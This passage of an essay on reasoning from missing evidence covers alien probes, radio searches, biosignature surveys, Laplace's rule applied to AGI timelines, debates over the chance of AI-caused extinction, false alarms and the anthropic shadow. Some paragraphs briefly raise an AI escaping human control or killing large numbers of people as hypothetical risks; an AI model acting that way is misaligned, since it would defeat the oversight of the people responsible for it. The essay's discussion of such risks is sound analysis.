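But the machines also make Fact A less certain. Hart's colonists would be living on Earth, where people would notice them. A probe might be a few metres of metal in the asteroid belt, where people have searched less than a thousandth of the volume closely enough to find it. Wright and colleagues say the truth of Fact A is "quite uncertain" if it means only that there are no alien machines in the Solar System. Tipler's argument therefore works only if the probes would contact us or copy themselves until nobody could overlook them.

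Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, studied the second kind, machines that spread between galaxies and leave each one unable to support observers. His model has three parameters, which are how often such outbreaks start, how fast they spread and when the first could have begun. If outbreaks could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, a rate of about one outbreak per million galaxies would be enough to overrun half the universe by now. Kipping treats this as a sharp limit on aggressive machines. It does not limit probes that arrive, make a few copies and stop. Even the limit on aggressive machines is complicated by the fact that an overrun galaxy would have no observers, so all observers would find their own galaxy untouched.

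### Listening for signals

Hart thought his argument made a large radio search "probably a waste of time and money". According to Gray, Senator William Proxmire used the same idea in 1981, citing Tipler, when he ended the following year's funding for NASA's search. Others have treated the lack of detected signals as evidence that nobody is transmitting.

Wright and colleagues calculated how much of the search had been done. A radio signal could come from any direction and distance, at any frequency, with a broad or narrow band, and continuously or only now and then. They combined these and other properties into an eight-dimensional space. Its limits included a distance of about 33,000 light years, frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz, and signals that repeat at least once a year. They found that the large radio surveys had covered about 6 parts in 10^18 of this space. That is equivalent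 to roughly 8,000 litres of the water in Earth's oceans, an amount between a large hot tub and a small swimming pool.

The astronomer Jill Tarter and her colleagues had earlier compared the search to a drinking glass of seawater. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) reports that their estimate ranged from 0.07 millilitres to 2,100 litres, depending on whether they assumed a transmitter lasts 100 years or 3 billion.

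Using any of these fractions as the detection probability would be a mistake. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that they count every part of the search space equally, although much of it may have little or no chance of containing a signal. The analysts who looked for Flight 447 avoided this problem by giving more weight to the likelier places on their map. If aliens prefer certain frequencies or transmit from near stars, a search in the right places could be far more informative than the fraction of the space it covers suggests. But nobody knows enough about aliens to assign those weights with much confidence.

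The surveys do support definite conclusions about narrower claims. Breakthrough Listen observed 692 stars between 1.1 and 1.9 gigahertz. According to Wright and colleagues, it would have detected any continuous narrowband signal sent toward us from near those stars with at least about half the effective power of the Arecibo planetary radar. The rule of three suggests that fewer than about 0.4% of similar stars have such a beacon. However, the survey could not rule out a network of weaker, one-megawatt transmitters spread through space less than a light year apart.

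Another search looked for the waste heat of civilisations that use most of the light in their galaxy. It examined 100,000 galaxies and found none in which a civilisation used more than 85% of the starlight. Wright and colleagues call this a weak limit but a necessary first step. They compare such limits to the result of an early experiment on neutrinos, particles from the Sun. A reviewer mocked that experiment as like standing on a mountain, reaching for the Moon, and concluding that the Moon was more than eight feet away. Wright and colleagues reply that people probably did learn something from reaching for the Moon.

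### Life of any kind

Microbes send no signals, but they can change a planet's atmosphere, as they did on Earth by adding oxygen. In *What if we find nothing?*, Angerhausen, Balbi and colleagues (2025) asked what astronomers could conclude if they checked many planets around other stars for a sign of life and never found it. They simulated surveys of 1 to 100 planets, using five priors for the fraction of planets that have the sign. The most optimistic prior came from counting Earth as inhabited and Venus and Mars as lifeless.

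After each failure they updated every prior and recorded the upper limit that the true fraction had a 99.9% chance of being below. The limit fell to 20% after about 40 planets and to 10% after about 80. These results are close to what the surgeons' rule of three gives with a stricter standard. Replacing 5% with 0.1% in that derivation changes the 3 to 6.9 and gives limits of about 17% and 9%. The prior based on the Solar System raises these limits to about 19% and 10%.

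The telescopes that might do this are still proposals, and some versions would observe too few planets. The study assumes that the basic design of the Large Interferometer for Exoplanets, a European-led project, would find six Earth-like candidates. Finding nothing on any of them would show only that the fraction is below 57%. A larger version, with 16 candidates, would lower that limit to 28%, and NASA's Habitable Worlds Observatory, with about 17 to 20, would lower it to roughly 25%.

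Angerhausen and colleagues then allowed for two kinds of error. Some planets may not belong in the survey, such as small gas planets that astronomers mistook for rocky ones. If half the planets don't belong, astronomers can compensate by observing twice as many. False negatives are a bigger problem. If 20% of the "no life" verdicts are wrong, the best estimate of the fraction can never fall below 20%, however many planets astronomers observe.

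That floor comes from a pessimistic reading of "80% sure", in which one in five of the apparently dead planets really has life. Suppose instead that the telescope misses one in five of the planets that do have life. If life is rare, it will miss few planets. The limit after 40 planets rises only from about 17% to 22%, and surveying more planets still lowers it. So astronomers would need to know which error rate they had measured before they could interpret a survey that found no life.

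Even a perfect survey of nearby planets would leave most of the Galaxy unchecked. In *Quantifying the information impact of future searches for exoplanetary biosignatures*, Balbi and Grimaldi (2020) assumed that the Galaxy has 10 billion potentially habitable planets, which would put about 3,500 within 100 light years. If astronomers checked all 3,500 and found nothing, someone who had started with no idea how common life is could rule out little more than the highest estimates, those above about a million planets with detectable life. If they found life on just one, the same person should be more than 95% sure that there are over 100,000 such planets. As with Sober's poor fossil record, finding something would be stronger evidence than finding nothing.

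### How confidently can anyone dismiss visitors?

None of this makes alien visitors likely, but Vinding, in *Can we confidently dismiss the existence of near aliens?*, argues against being more than 99.99% sure that no advanced aliens are on or around Earth. He once planned a short book on why humans would never meet any, and he still thinks there are good reasons for doubt. He considers three possible grounds for such confidence.

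The first ground for doubting that aliens have visited is a very low prior, since intelligent life may be extremely rare and the rest of the universe looks empty. Vinding replies that the Galaxy may have 300 million habitable planets, and that life could be clustered here if it spread between planets or if our Galaxy suits it unusually well. The second ground is that the necessary technology is impossible. He would not put the chance of that much above 50%, given how far ahead of us such a civilisation might be. The third is that we would have seen the visitors, but he thinks they might well stay out of sight to study us.

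His rough estimates are a 10% chance that some civilisation could have reached us by now, a 10% chance that it is here if so, and a 10% chance that visitors would leave no trace at all. The first two give a prior of 1% that visitors are here. If people have seen nothing truly unusual, that probability falls to about 0.1%. All of the remaining probability is for visitors who leave no trace, just as most of the probability left after the search of the cabin was for the owl.

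Vinding suspects that people have occasionally seen truly unusual objects. He puts the chance of such sightings at 30% if aliens are here and 1.5% if they are not, which would raise the probability that aliens are here to about 17%. But the evidence consists of reports of unusual objects, and these would be common even without aliens because pilots and sensors make mistakes. If the chance of such reports without aliens is 50% instead of 1.5%, the probability that aliens are here falls to 0.6%, which is lower than his starting estimate.

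Some common reasons for dismissing alien visitors are weak. Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, quotes the writer Isaac Asimov and the astronomer Seth Shostak, who both found it hard to believe that anyone would spend so much energy crossing space just to tease us. Lane objects that this assumes large ships with pilots, when a visiting craft might be small and have no pilot. The argument that life is too rare can also be overstated. Tipler cites an estimate by the biologist Francisco Ayala that an Earthlike planet with single-celled life has less than a 1 in 10^1,000,000 chance of producing an intelligent species. Even if you were 99% sure that Ayala was right, nearly all of your prior probability of aliens would come from the 1% chance that he was wrong.

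A better case for dismissing alien visits combines the physical difficulty of travel with Hart's argument. If travel between stars is very hard, nobody has come. If it is easy and civilisations are common, some should have openly settled here long ago. For aliens to be visiting now, travel must be feasible, civilisations must be rare or restrained enough to have left Earth unsettled, and at least one must be here anyway, undetected. Each of these conditions is possible, but all three together are much less likely than any one alone.

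On Vinding's own figures, someone could be 99.99% sure that there are no alien visitors without starting from an extraordinary prior. If visitors would have a 10% chance of staying quiet, anyone who starts below about one in 1,000 ends up below one in 10,000 after seeing nothing. Replacing his two chances of 10% with two chances of 3% would make the prior low enough, and he grants that priors even a few orders of magnitude below his own could be defensible. He is right that nobody has searched well enough to justify near-certainty by searching alone. In his calculation, the prior is already one in 100, and seeing nothing lowers it by a factor of ten, to about one in 1,000.

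## Base rates and the choice of comparison cases

Many searches lower a belief by much less than the factor of ten in Vinding's estimate. If nobody has searched, the detection probability is zero and the posterior equals the prior, so any confidence in the answer must come from something other than the absence of evidence.

When people judge a claim without direct evidence, they usually rely on a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind happen. Scott Alexander gives an example in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. If there is no evidence that a drug cures cancer, he suspects that it doesn't, because most things don't cure cancer. There is also no evidence that Henry VIII had a spleen, but Alexander thinks he did, because almost everybody has one.

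Someone who says "there is no evidence" about an untested drug may be right because of a base rate they haven't stated. Leaving it unstated does little harm with drugs, since researchers have tested thousands of them. A speculative risk has no earlier cases of its own, so people have to take a base rate from cases that seem similar, and their choice of cases can move the estimate from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

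### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. After three sunrises, the sun has risen on 100% of the days observed, but three days are hardly enough to make anyone certain that it will rise on the fourth.

Laplace assumed that the event has the same unknown chance *p* in every trial, and that every value of *p* from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. For an event that has never happened in *n* trials, the calculation goes like this:

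1. For any particular *p*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*.
2. Averaging this over all values of *p* gives 1/(*n* + 1).
3. In the same way, the average chance of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2).
4. Dividing the result of step 3 by that of step 2 gives the chance that a run of *n* failures will continue, which is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

The chance that the event happens on the next trial is therefore 1/(*n* + 2). You get the same figure if you pretend you had seen one success and one failure before you started counting. The hospital that moved 100 heart patients without a cardiac arrest would estimate the chance of one on the next move at 1/102, the same figure of about 1% that an even spread of belief gave earlier.

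### Sixty-four years without human-level AI

Davidson (2021) applied this rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He estimated when AGI would arrive, not how dangerous it would be. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the usual starting date for AI as a field, and heard every year how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet.

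By 2020, researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years, so Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance, or about 1.5%, that they succeed in the following year. The chance that they fail in all 16 years up to 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or about 80%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

Davidson did not trust this answer, because the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. The answer also depends on the length chosen for each trial, even though that choice changes nothing about AI. The chance of success within the first ten years is 83% if each trial lasts two years and 99% if each lasts a month.

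Davidson replaced Laplace's 50% with a more sensible starting figure. Laplace's rule adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Davidson kept the one imaginary success but added many more imaginary failures. With 299 of them, the chance of success in the first year is 1 in 300, and the chance of at least one success reaches 50% only after 299 years. After 64 real failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, which gives about a 4% chance of success by 2036.

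Past failures matter much less when the starting estimate is low. After 64 years without success, someone who started at 50% a year would cut their yearly estimate to a thirty-third of what it was, while someone who started at 1 in 300 would cut it by less than a fifth, because they never expected success that soon. Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far was not strong evidence against its arriving by 2036. Anyone who put the chance of AGI by then well below 5% must have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

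To choose the starting figure, Davidson needed a reference class, the set of past cases from which to take a base rate. He tried several:

- Scientific fields have often built the ambitious things they set out to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for having listed only successes. His estimates from this class ran from 1 in 300 to 1 in 50 a year.
- Inventions that transform work and society are rare. Assuming that history contains two of them, he put the yearly chance of AGI below 1 in 130.
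- Mathematicians resolve a notable open conjecture with a chance of about 1 in 170 each year. This class had the best data, but he thought it the least relevant, since proving a conjecture is not much like building AGI.

He considered all these arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his best guess. Over that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 runs from 1.5% to about 9%.

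He also questioned whether each year should count as one trial. Far more people were working on AI in 2020 than in 1956, and they had far more powerful computers. So he tried counting a trial for each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research effort as a whole, which meant more trials each year. He then tried counting a trial for each 1% increase in the computing used to train the largest AI system. Computing was getting cheaper and companies were spending more on it, so a great many of these trials fell between 2020 and 2036.

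| What counts as a trial | Low estimate of AGI by 2036 | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three approaches, reserved a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The starting date can matter as much as the unit. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a failure, on the grounds that people were already trying to automate their work then, reduces the 4% to 0.2%. But inventors in 3000 BC achieved much less in a year than modern ones do. When Davidson weighted each year by its technological progress, the thousands of years before 1956 counted as only 139 trials, and the estimate rose to about 3%.

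A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of Davidson's model on the forum LessWrong, objected that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" at AGI. Davidson's defence is that the trials need not be taken literally, because they are a way of spreading belief over how much effort AGI might require. A more serious limitation, which he acknowledged, is that his method ignores evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought this made his figures too high for the next few years, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Such evidence now points the other way. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, notes that an internal OpenAI model recently solved Navier-Stokes, a famous open problem about the flow of fluids. A forecast based only on AGI's failure to arrive each year since 1956 would leave out this evidence.

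### Radical uncertainty and an alien starship

The economist Tyler Cowen and Alexander disagree about danger, where choosing a comparison is even harder. In an interview from before GPT-4's release, excerpted in Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said of the idea that AI would destroy the world, "I just don't see the evidence." He pointed out that AI at the time predicted text and could not act on the physical world in the way such a disaster would require. That was a good reason to think those systems were safe, but it did not apply to later ones.

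Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argued that nobody at the beginning of printing or of the fossil fuel era had any real idea what changes would follow, so nobody can say where AI will lead. He recommended "radical agnosticism", in which "all specific scenarios are pretty unlikely", and called extinction a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future. He also warned that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is much easier to describe than the ways a society might hold together.

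Alexander calls it the safe uncertainty fallacy to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He asks the reader to suppose that astronomers have spotted a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but few people would find that reassuring.

He then looks for a better version of Cowen's argument, which may be that extinction is only one of a hundred possible outcomes and so has a 1% chance. The aliens on the ship might also want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium or settle on Venus, but listing more possibilities doesn't make the ship less dangerous. The outcomes are not equally likely, and some are much more detailed than others. Laplace's rule had a similar problem when it gave different answers for months and years.

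Cowen is right that any one detailed story about the future is unlikely, but many unlikely stories can share an ending. If there were 200 ways for AI to kill everyone, each with a 0.1% chance, and no two could happen together, the total risk would be 20%. The chances of stories that end well add up in the same way, so you can't tell which ending to expect from the fact that each story is unlikely.

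Alternatively, Cowen may have been relying on a low base rate. Alexander imagines someone arguing that none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began has killed humanity, which suggests a risk of about 0%. He answers that more intelligent species have succeeded less intelligent ones about a dozen times, as *Homo erectus* succeeded *Homo habilis*, and by his account wiped them out every time, which suggests a risk of about 100%. He borrows the name "reference class tennis" for this exchange, along with the advice that the only way to win is not to play.

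Laplace's rule gives the two sides very different estimates. After a hundred harmless inventions, the chance that the next one kills everyone is 1/102, or about 1%. If the comparison cases are instead a dozen successions in which the earlier species died out, the chance that the next succession is fatal is 13/14, or about 93%. Neither comparison is close, because printing presses did not pursue goals, and *Homo habilis* did not design its successor or get to test it first.

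Still, you can't avoid choosing a comparison class, because any estimate you give will reflect some view of what AI resembles. But you could do what Davidson did and give each class a weight instead of picking one. Someone who thought there was a 90% chance that AI would behave like an ordinary invention, and a 10% chance that it would behave like a successor species, would put the risk at about 10%. With weights of 99% and 1%, the risk would be about 2%. Almost all of the disagreement is then over the weights. Counting more inventions won't help much to settle those, so people have to argue about how AI systems work and what could control them.

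Alexander's reply refutes the claim that uncertainty by itself makes a risk small, but it does not support his own estimate, which was 33% when he wrote the reply. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, says Alexander's published estimates range from one in five to one in three. Alexander says that a statement you know nothing about, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should get 50%. But people do know something about AI, and Laplace's rule predicted AGI in the 1950s because it started from 50%.

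Cowen's position has a different weakness because he isn't agnostic. He expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, and he supports this by pointing out that printing and fire turned out well on the whole. This argument depends on AI belonging in the same reference class as printing and fire. His essay also says that the present calm will end whatever we do about AI, so we can't keep things as they are. If true, that would bear on whether to go ahead with AI, but it would not make AI less likely to kill us.

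More recently, Cowen has been asking people who fear AI for predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) replies in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.* that such people have mostly advised him to buy shares, such as Nvidia's. Like the optimists, they expect AI to become enormously powerful. A rising share price is therefore about equally likely on either view, which makes it poor evidence about which is right.

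### An event unlike any other

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not rely on anyone's estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction, because there are no good comparison cases.

An insurer estimates your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor suppose that choosing different drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Political events are harder to estimate this way, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro, though it would have been the first of its kind, still belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree but think extinction from AI is much closer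 to unique. People have compared it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor say none of these bears on whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

It is possible to make sound estimates of some unprecedented risks. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts. From these they can work out how much rarer impacts become as size increases, and extend the pattern to impacts larger than any on record. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Narayanan and Kapoor think these methods work only because an asteroid impact is a purely physical event.

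*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a similar attempt for AI. Tetlock and others have set up a project in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. The smaller losses are, or may soon be, common enough for people to check the forecasts. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These figures will be informative if large AI disasters have the same causes as small ones. A thousand deaths from faulty medical software, for example, would be weak evidence about an AI that escaped human control.

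Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters are guessing when they have neither a reference class nor a reliable theory. They cite a tournament from late 2022 in which AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events) spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

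Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that track records can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom never gives a figure below 1%. By their calculation, you would need about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other would score better under a common scoring rule. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates rare risks.

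Narayanan and Kapoor go too far. They need so many questions because their two forecasters answer different ones, and only about one in a hundred concerns a rare event. If both forecasters answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough. The rule of three gives a simpler check. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance and none happens, the estimates were probably too high. Narayanan and Kapoor are right, however, that three hundred questions about earthquakes and elections would not show that a forecaster is good at predicting extinction from AI.

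Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why the published figures may be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives 0% to an event that then happens, which encourages higher estimates. They mention that there are reasons for underestimates too, but set these aside because they think whoever wants to restrict people's freedom has to justify the numbers. That principle is about how governments should act, not how likely extinction is. Their argument gives readers reason to trust the 3% less, but it doesn't show that the true figure is lower, and they admit that they "just can't know for sure".

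### How often warnings prove false

Past warnings are another reference class. If nearly all of them were false, that would be some reason to doubt a new one before looking at its details. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how many were false. They collected 88 cases that critics had called needless regulation of health or environmental risks, and checked each against later scientific reviews. The chapter builds on *Categorizing mistaken false positives in regulation of human and environmental health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007).

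Only four of the 88 cases held up as false alarms. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had more corn planted in case a crop disease returned, but it didn't. In 1976 the US government began vaccinating the whole country against a swine flu epidemic that never came. In 1977 it required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin. The fourth case was its slowness to allow the irradiation of food to kill germs. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and for another third the science was still unsettled. The rest included alarms that no regulator had acted on and measures that had replaced one risk with another.

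The figure of 4 in 88 is not a reliable estimate of how often warnings are false, because Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and scientists were later highly confident that there had been no danger. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, but they left it out because no government had restricted the vaccine. Scientists also rarely declare anything safe. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had put only one substance in its category for those that probably do not cause cancer in humans. Under such a strict standard, many false alarms would remain unsettled indefinitely.

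The sample is also unusual because most of the 88 cases came from a few books and lists by people looking for exaggerated fears. Such lists should contain a higher share of false alarms than a random sample of warnings, so it is striking that about a third of the cases were real risks. The study can't provide a base rate for warnings in general, because the researchers didn't count all the warnings that regulators and scientists had ever received. It does show that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable.

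The swine flu case shows how a base rate can mislead even careful people. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the 1918 flu, and one died. As officials understood the record, every new strain had caused a major epidemic. Some also believed that epidemics came every eleven years, since there had been one in 1946, 1957 and 1968. President Ford committed $135 million to vaccines. About 40 million people had been inoculated by the time the programme broke down, and some died as a result of the vaccine. No epidemic came. If officials had three earlier strains to go on, Laplace's rule would have given the fourth an 80% chance of causing an epidemic, which is high enough to justify making the vaccine but leaves a 20% chance of no epidemic. One member of the advisory committee had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer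 signs of an epidemic.

Sceptics about AI often cite a different set of failures. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, recalls that H. G. Wells announced after the Second World War that the end of all life was near, and that the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared in 1979 that the world was moving inevitably towards nuclear war. Recht (2026), in *The Doom Franchise*, compares AI forecasts to Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*, which predicted that the world would run out of food in the 1970s. These examples show that eminent people can be confident and wrong about catastrophe, but they were chosen because they failed, so they don't show how often such warnings fail. For human extinction, a list of past predictions can only contain failures, because nobody would survive to record a correct one.

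People who predicted that AI would stall have a poor record too. According to Alexander, the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that AI systems would become much more capable, and each time they did. If Ehrlich's famine prediction counts against people who fear AI, these forecasts should count against people who expect AI to stop improving. But Pinker's errors were about what AI would be able to do, and he could still be right that it won't kill us.

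## What humanity's survival so far can and cannot show

The simplest argument that human extinction is unlikely is that it has never happened. This is a good argument about asteroids, volcanoes and plagues, which have threatened people for a very long time. If they were likely to kill everyone in any given century, they would probably have done so already. The argument is poor for new dangers, which people have not faced for long. Even for the old ones, it is complicated by the fact that nobody would be here to notice if humanity had died out.

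### Two hundred thousand years without an extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how large the natural risk could be, given how long humans have lasted. Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans were alive about 195,000 years ago, which they rounded to 200,000. They assumed a constant hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in the next period given that it has not happened yet. If that chance is *p* a year, the chance of surviving *n* years in a row is

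(1 − *p*)^*n*

The surgeons' rule of three comes from the same expression, with *n* counting operations instead of years. When *p* is small, the expression is very close to e^(−*np*). At a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, *np* is 200,000/14,000, or about 14.3, and the chance of lasting 200,000 years is about 6 in 10 million. At 1 in 87,000, *np* is about 2.3 and the chance is about 10%, so a species would need some luck, but not an extraordinary amount, to last as long as ours has.

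Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that the yearly risk of human extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 is about 0.1% a century. As with the rule of three, you need a prior to turn these bounds into a probability for the risk itself. But only a very lopsided prior would leave you believing in a risk that gave humanity less than a one in a million chance of surviving this long. Laplace's rule puts the risk for next year at about 1 in 200,000.

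A longer record gives a tighter limit. If the human record starts with a Moroccan fossil from about 315,000 years ago, the limit falls from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000. This figure is less convincing because it treats the whole genus as one survivor, when every species in it except ours has died out.

### Dangers newer than the record

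The bound covers only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, so most of those 200,000 years provide no evidence about the risk they pose. After 81 years without human extinction, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3.7% a year, roughly 500 times as high as 1 in 14,000.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think the risks people have created are probably larger than the natural ones, though they admit the evidence for this is much more speculative. They cite President Kennedy, who put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000. Kennedy was guessing and the one in 1,000 is an assumption, so this is weak evidence that the risk was high, but humanity's long record of survival doesn't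 contradict it.

The bounds are still somewhat useful when modern life makes an old danger worse. Suppose someone claims that a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everybody. Given the bounds, this implies that modern conditions, such as air travel, have made disease at least 14 times as dangerous as it used to be, and perhaps more than 870 times. We can then ask them how modern conditions could have increased the danger that much.

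Humans have some protection against new dangers as well as old ones. *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in all the environments where people live, before the survivors could learn to respond. This is a reason to expect most disasters to fall short of extinction, but it is based on how people live now, not on how long they have survived. Humanity has no record of surviving a technology that nobody has built yet, such as an AI more capable than any so far. Similarly, the same 200,000 years of survival could not have shown people in 1900 whether later weapons would threaten humanity.

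### The net and the shadow

In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Ichthyologist Quotes*, Eddington imagines a scientist who studies fish. The scientist looks over the catch in his net and concludes that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller sea creatures, but the net can't catch them. The scientist answers that "what my net can't catch isn't fish".

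Eddington's net, which he used to describe the limits of physics, also illustrates an observation selection effect, a distortion that arises because some outcomes would leave nobody, or no instrument, to record them. Anyone who looks into their species' history will find that it has survived so far, whether their planet is safe or dangerous.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the chance of disasters that could have killed them, because only survivors can examine the record. In the paper's example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 with anyone to study the rocks. Only 50 of these, or 9%, would have an eruption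 in their past, while the true chance of 50% is 5.5 times as high.

This gap is larger for deadlier events. If a certain kind of eruption always killed everyone, nobody would be alive to find a trace of one, however common such eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that are certain to be fatal. They add that nobody could discover that a 100-kilometre asteroid had hit Earth in the last million years, so the lack of a crater from such an impact does not show that these asteroids are rare.

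Selection can also make catastrophes look more common than they are. Ćirković's earlier *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) suggests that the asteroid impact that probably ended the age of the dinosaurs would have led to humans only if the asteroid's size fell within a narrow range. If so, people were bound to find one large impact in their past, and counting it could inflate estimates of how often such impacts happen.

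### Why the shadow may vanish

Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the shadow makes essentially no difference to estimates of risk. He accepts the arithmetic behind the 5.5 but thinks it addresses the wrong question. The calculation assumes a 50% chance of an eruption and works out what survivors' records would look like, whereas survivors know their record and want to work out the chance.

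Two kinds of hypothetical planet illustrate the difference. Quiet planets have a 1 in 11 chance of an eruption in each period, and dangerous planets have a 1 in 2 chance. On both kinds, each eruption has a 90% chance of killing everyone on the planet. The example starts with a million planets of each kind and runs for 11 periods.

| | Quiet planets | Dangerous planets |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
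| With survivors after 11 periods | about 391,000 | about 1,393 |
| With survivors and exactly one past eruption | about 38,600 | about 537 |

A 1 in 2 chance of eruption per period would normally produce five or six eruptions in 11 periods, but the dangerous planets with survivors have had only one on average. Their records make eruptions look much rarer than they are, as Ćirković and colleagues said. But hardly any dangerous planets have survivors. Among planets with survivors and exactly one past eruption, the quiet ones outnumber the dangerous ones by about 72 to 1. If you found that record on your own planet and had no other reason to favour either kind, you should be almost sure your planet was quiet. You would reach the same answer by counting eruptions and ignoring the shadow.

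The deadliness of the eruptions makes no difference here. Once you know there was exactly one, the chance that it spared everyone is 10% on either kind of planet, so it cancels when you compare the two, just as the rarity of fossils did in Sober's model when somebody found one.

A more general formula in *Anthropic Shadow* supports Thomas on this point. It covers a series of periods in which disasters of unknown frequency and deadliness may strike. For a record of two disasters in four periods, it gives an average estimate of 50% for the chance of a disaster in each period. This matches both the observed frequency and the result of Laplace's rule, so the formula makes no correction for a shadow.

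Thomas also answers the fishing net example. Suppose you know that someone designed the net to catch every fish in a particular pond. The wide holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish, even though the net could never have caught one. Similarly, he argues, humanity's long survival is evidence that fatal disasters are rare, even though nobody could have observed its extinction.

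### Whether your own existence is evidence

The table still shows an anthropic shadow if you leave out the planets where everyone died. About 39% of the surviving dangerous planets have exactly one past eruption, compared with about 10% of the surviving quiet ones, so the same record of one eruption now favours a dangerous planet by about 4 to 1. The disagreement is over whether to count the fact that anyone survived as evidence, or to take it for granted before looking at the record.

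What humanity's survival shows depends partly on how you came to be looking at a surviving planet. Thomas imagines a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This shows nothing about the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. If he had chosen ten young people at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be impressive. A case in the discussion of *Anthropically blind*, a LessWrong essay that rejects the anthropic shadow, is more like that of the centenarians. A hero is summoned to a world that has survived 1,079 attempts to fight a menace called the Dust. Nobody can be summoned to the worlds that have been destroyed, so the hero should take little comfort from this world's survival.

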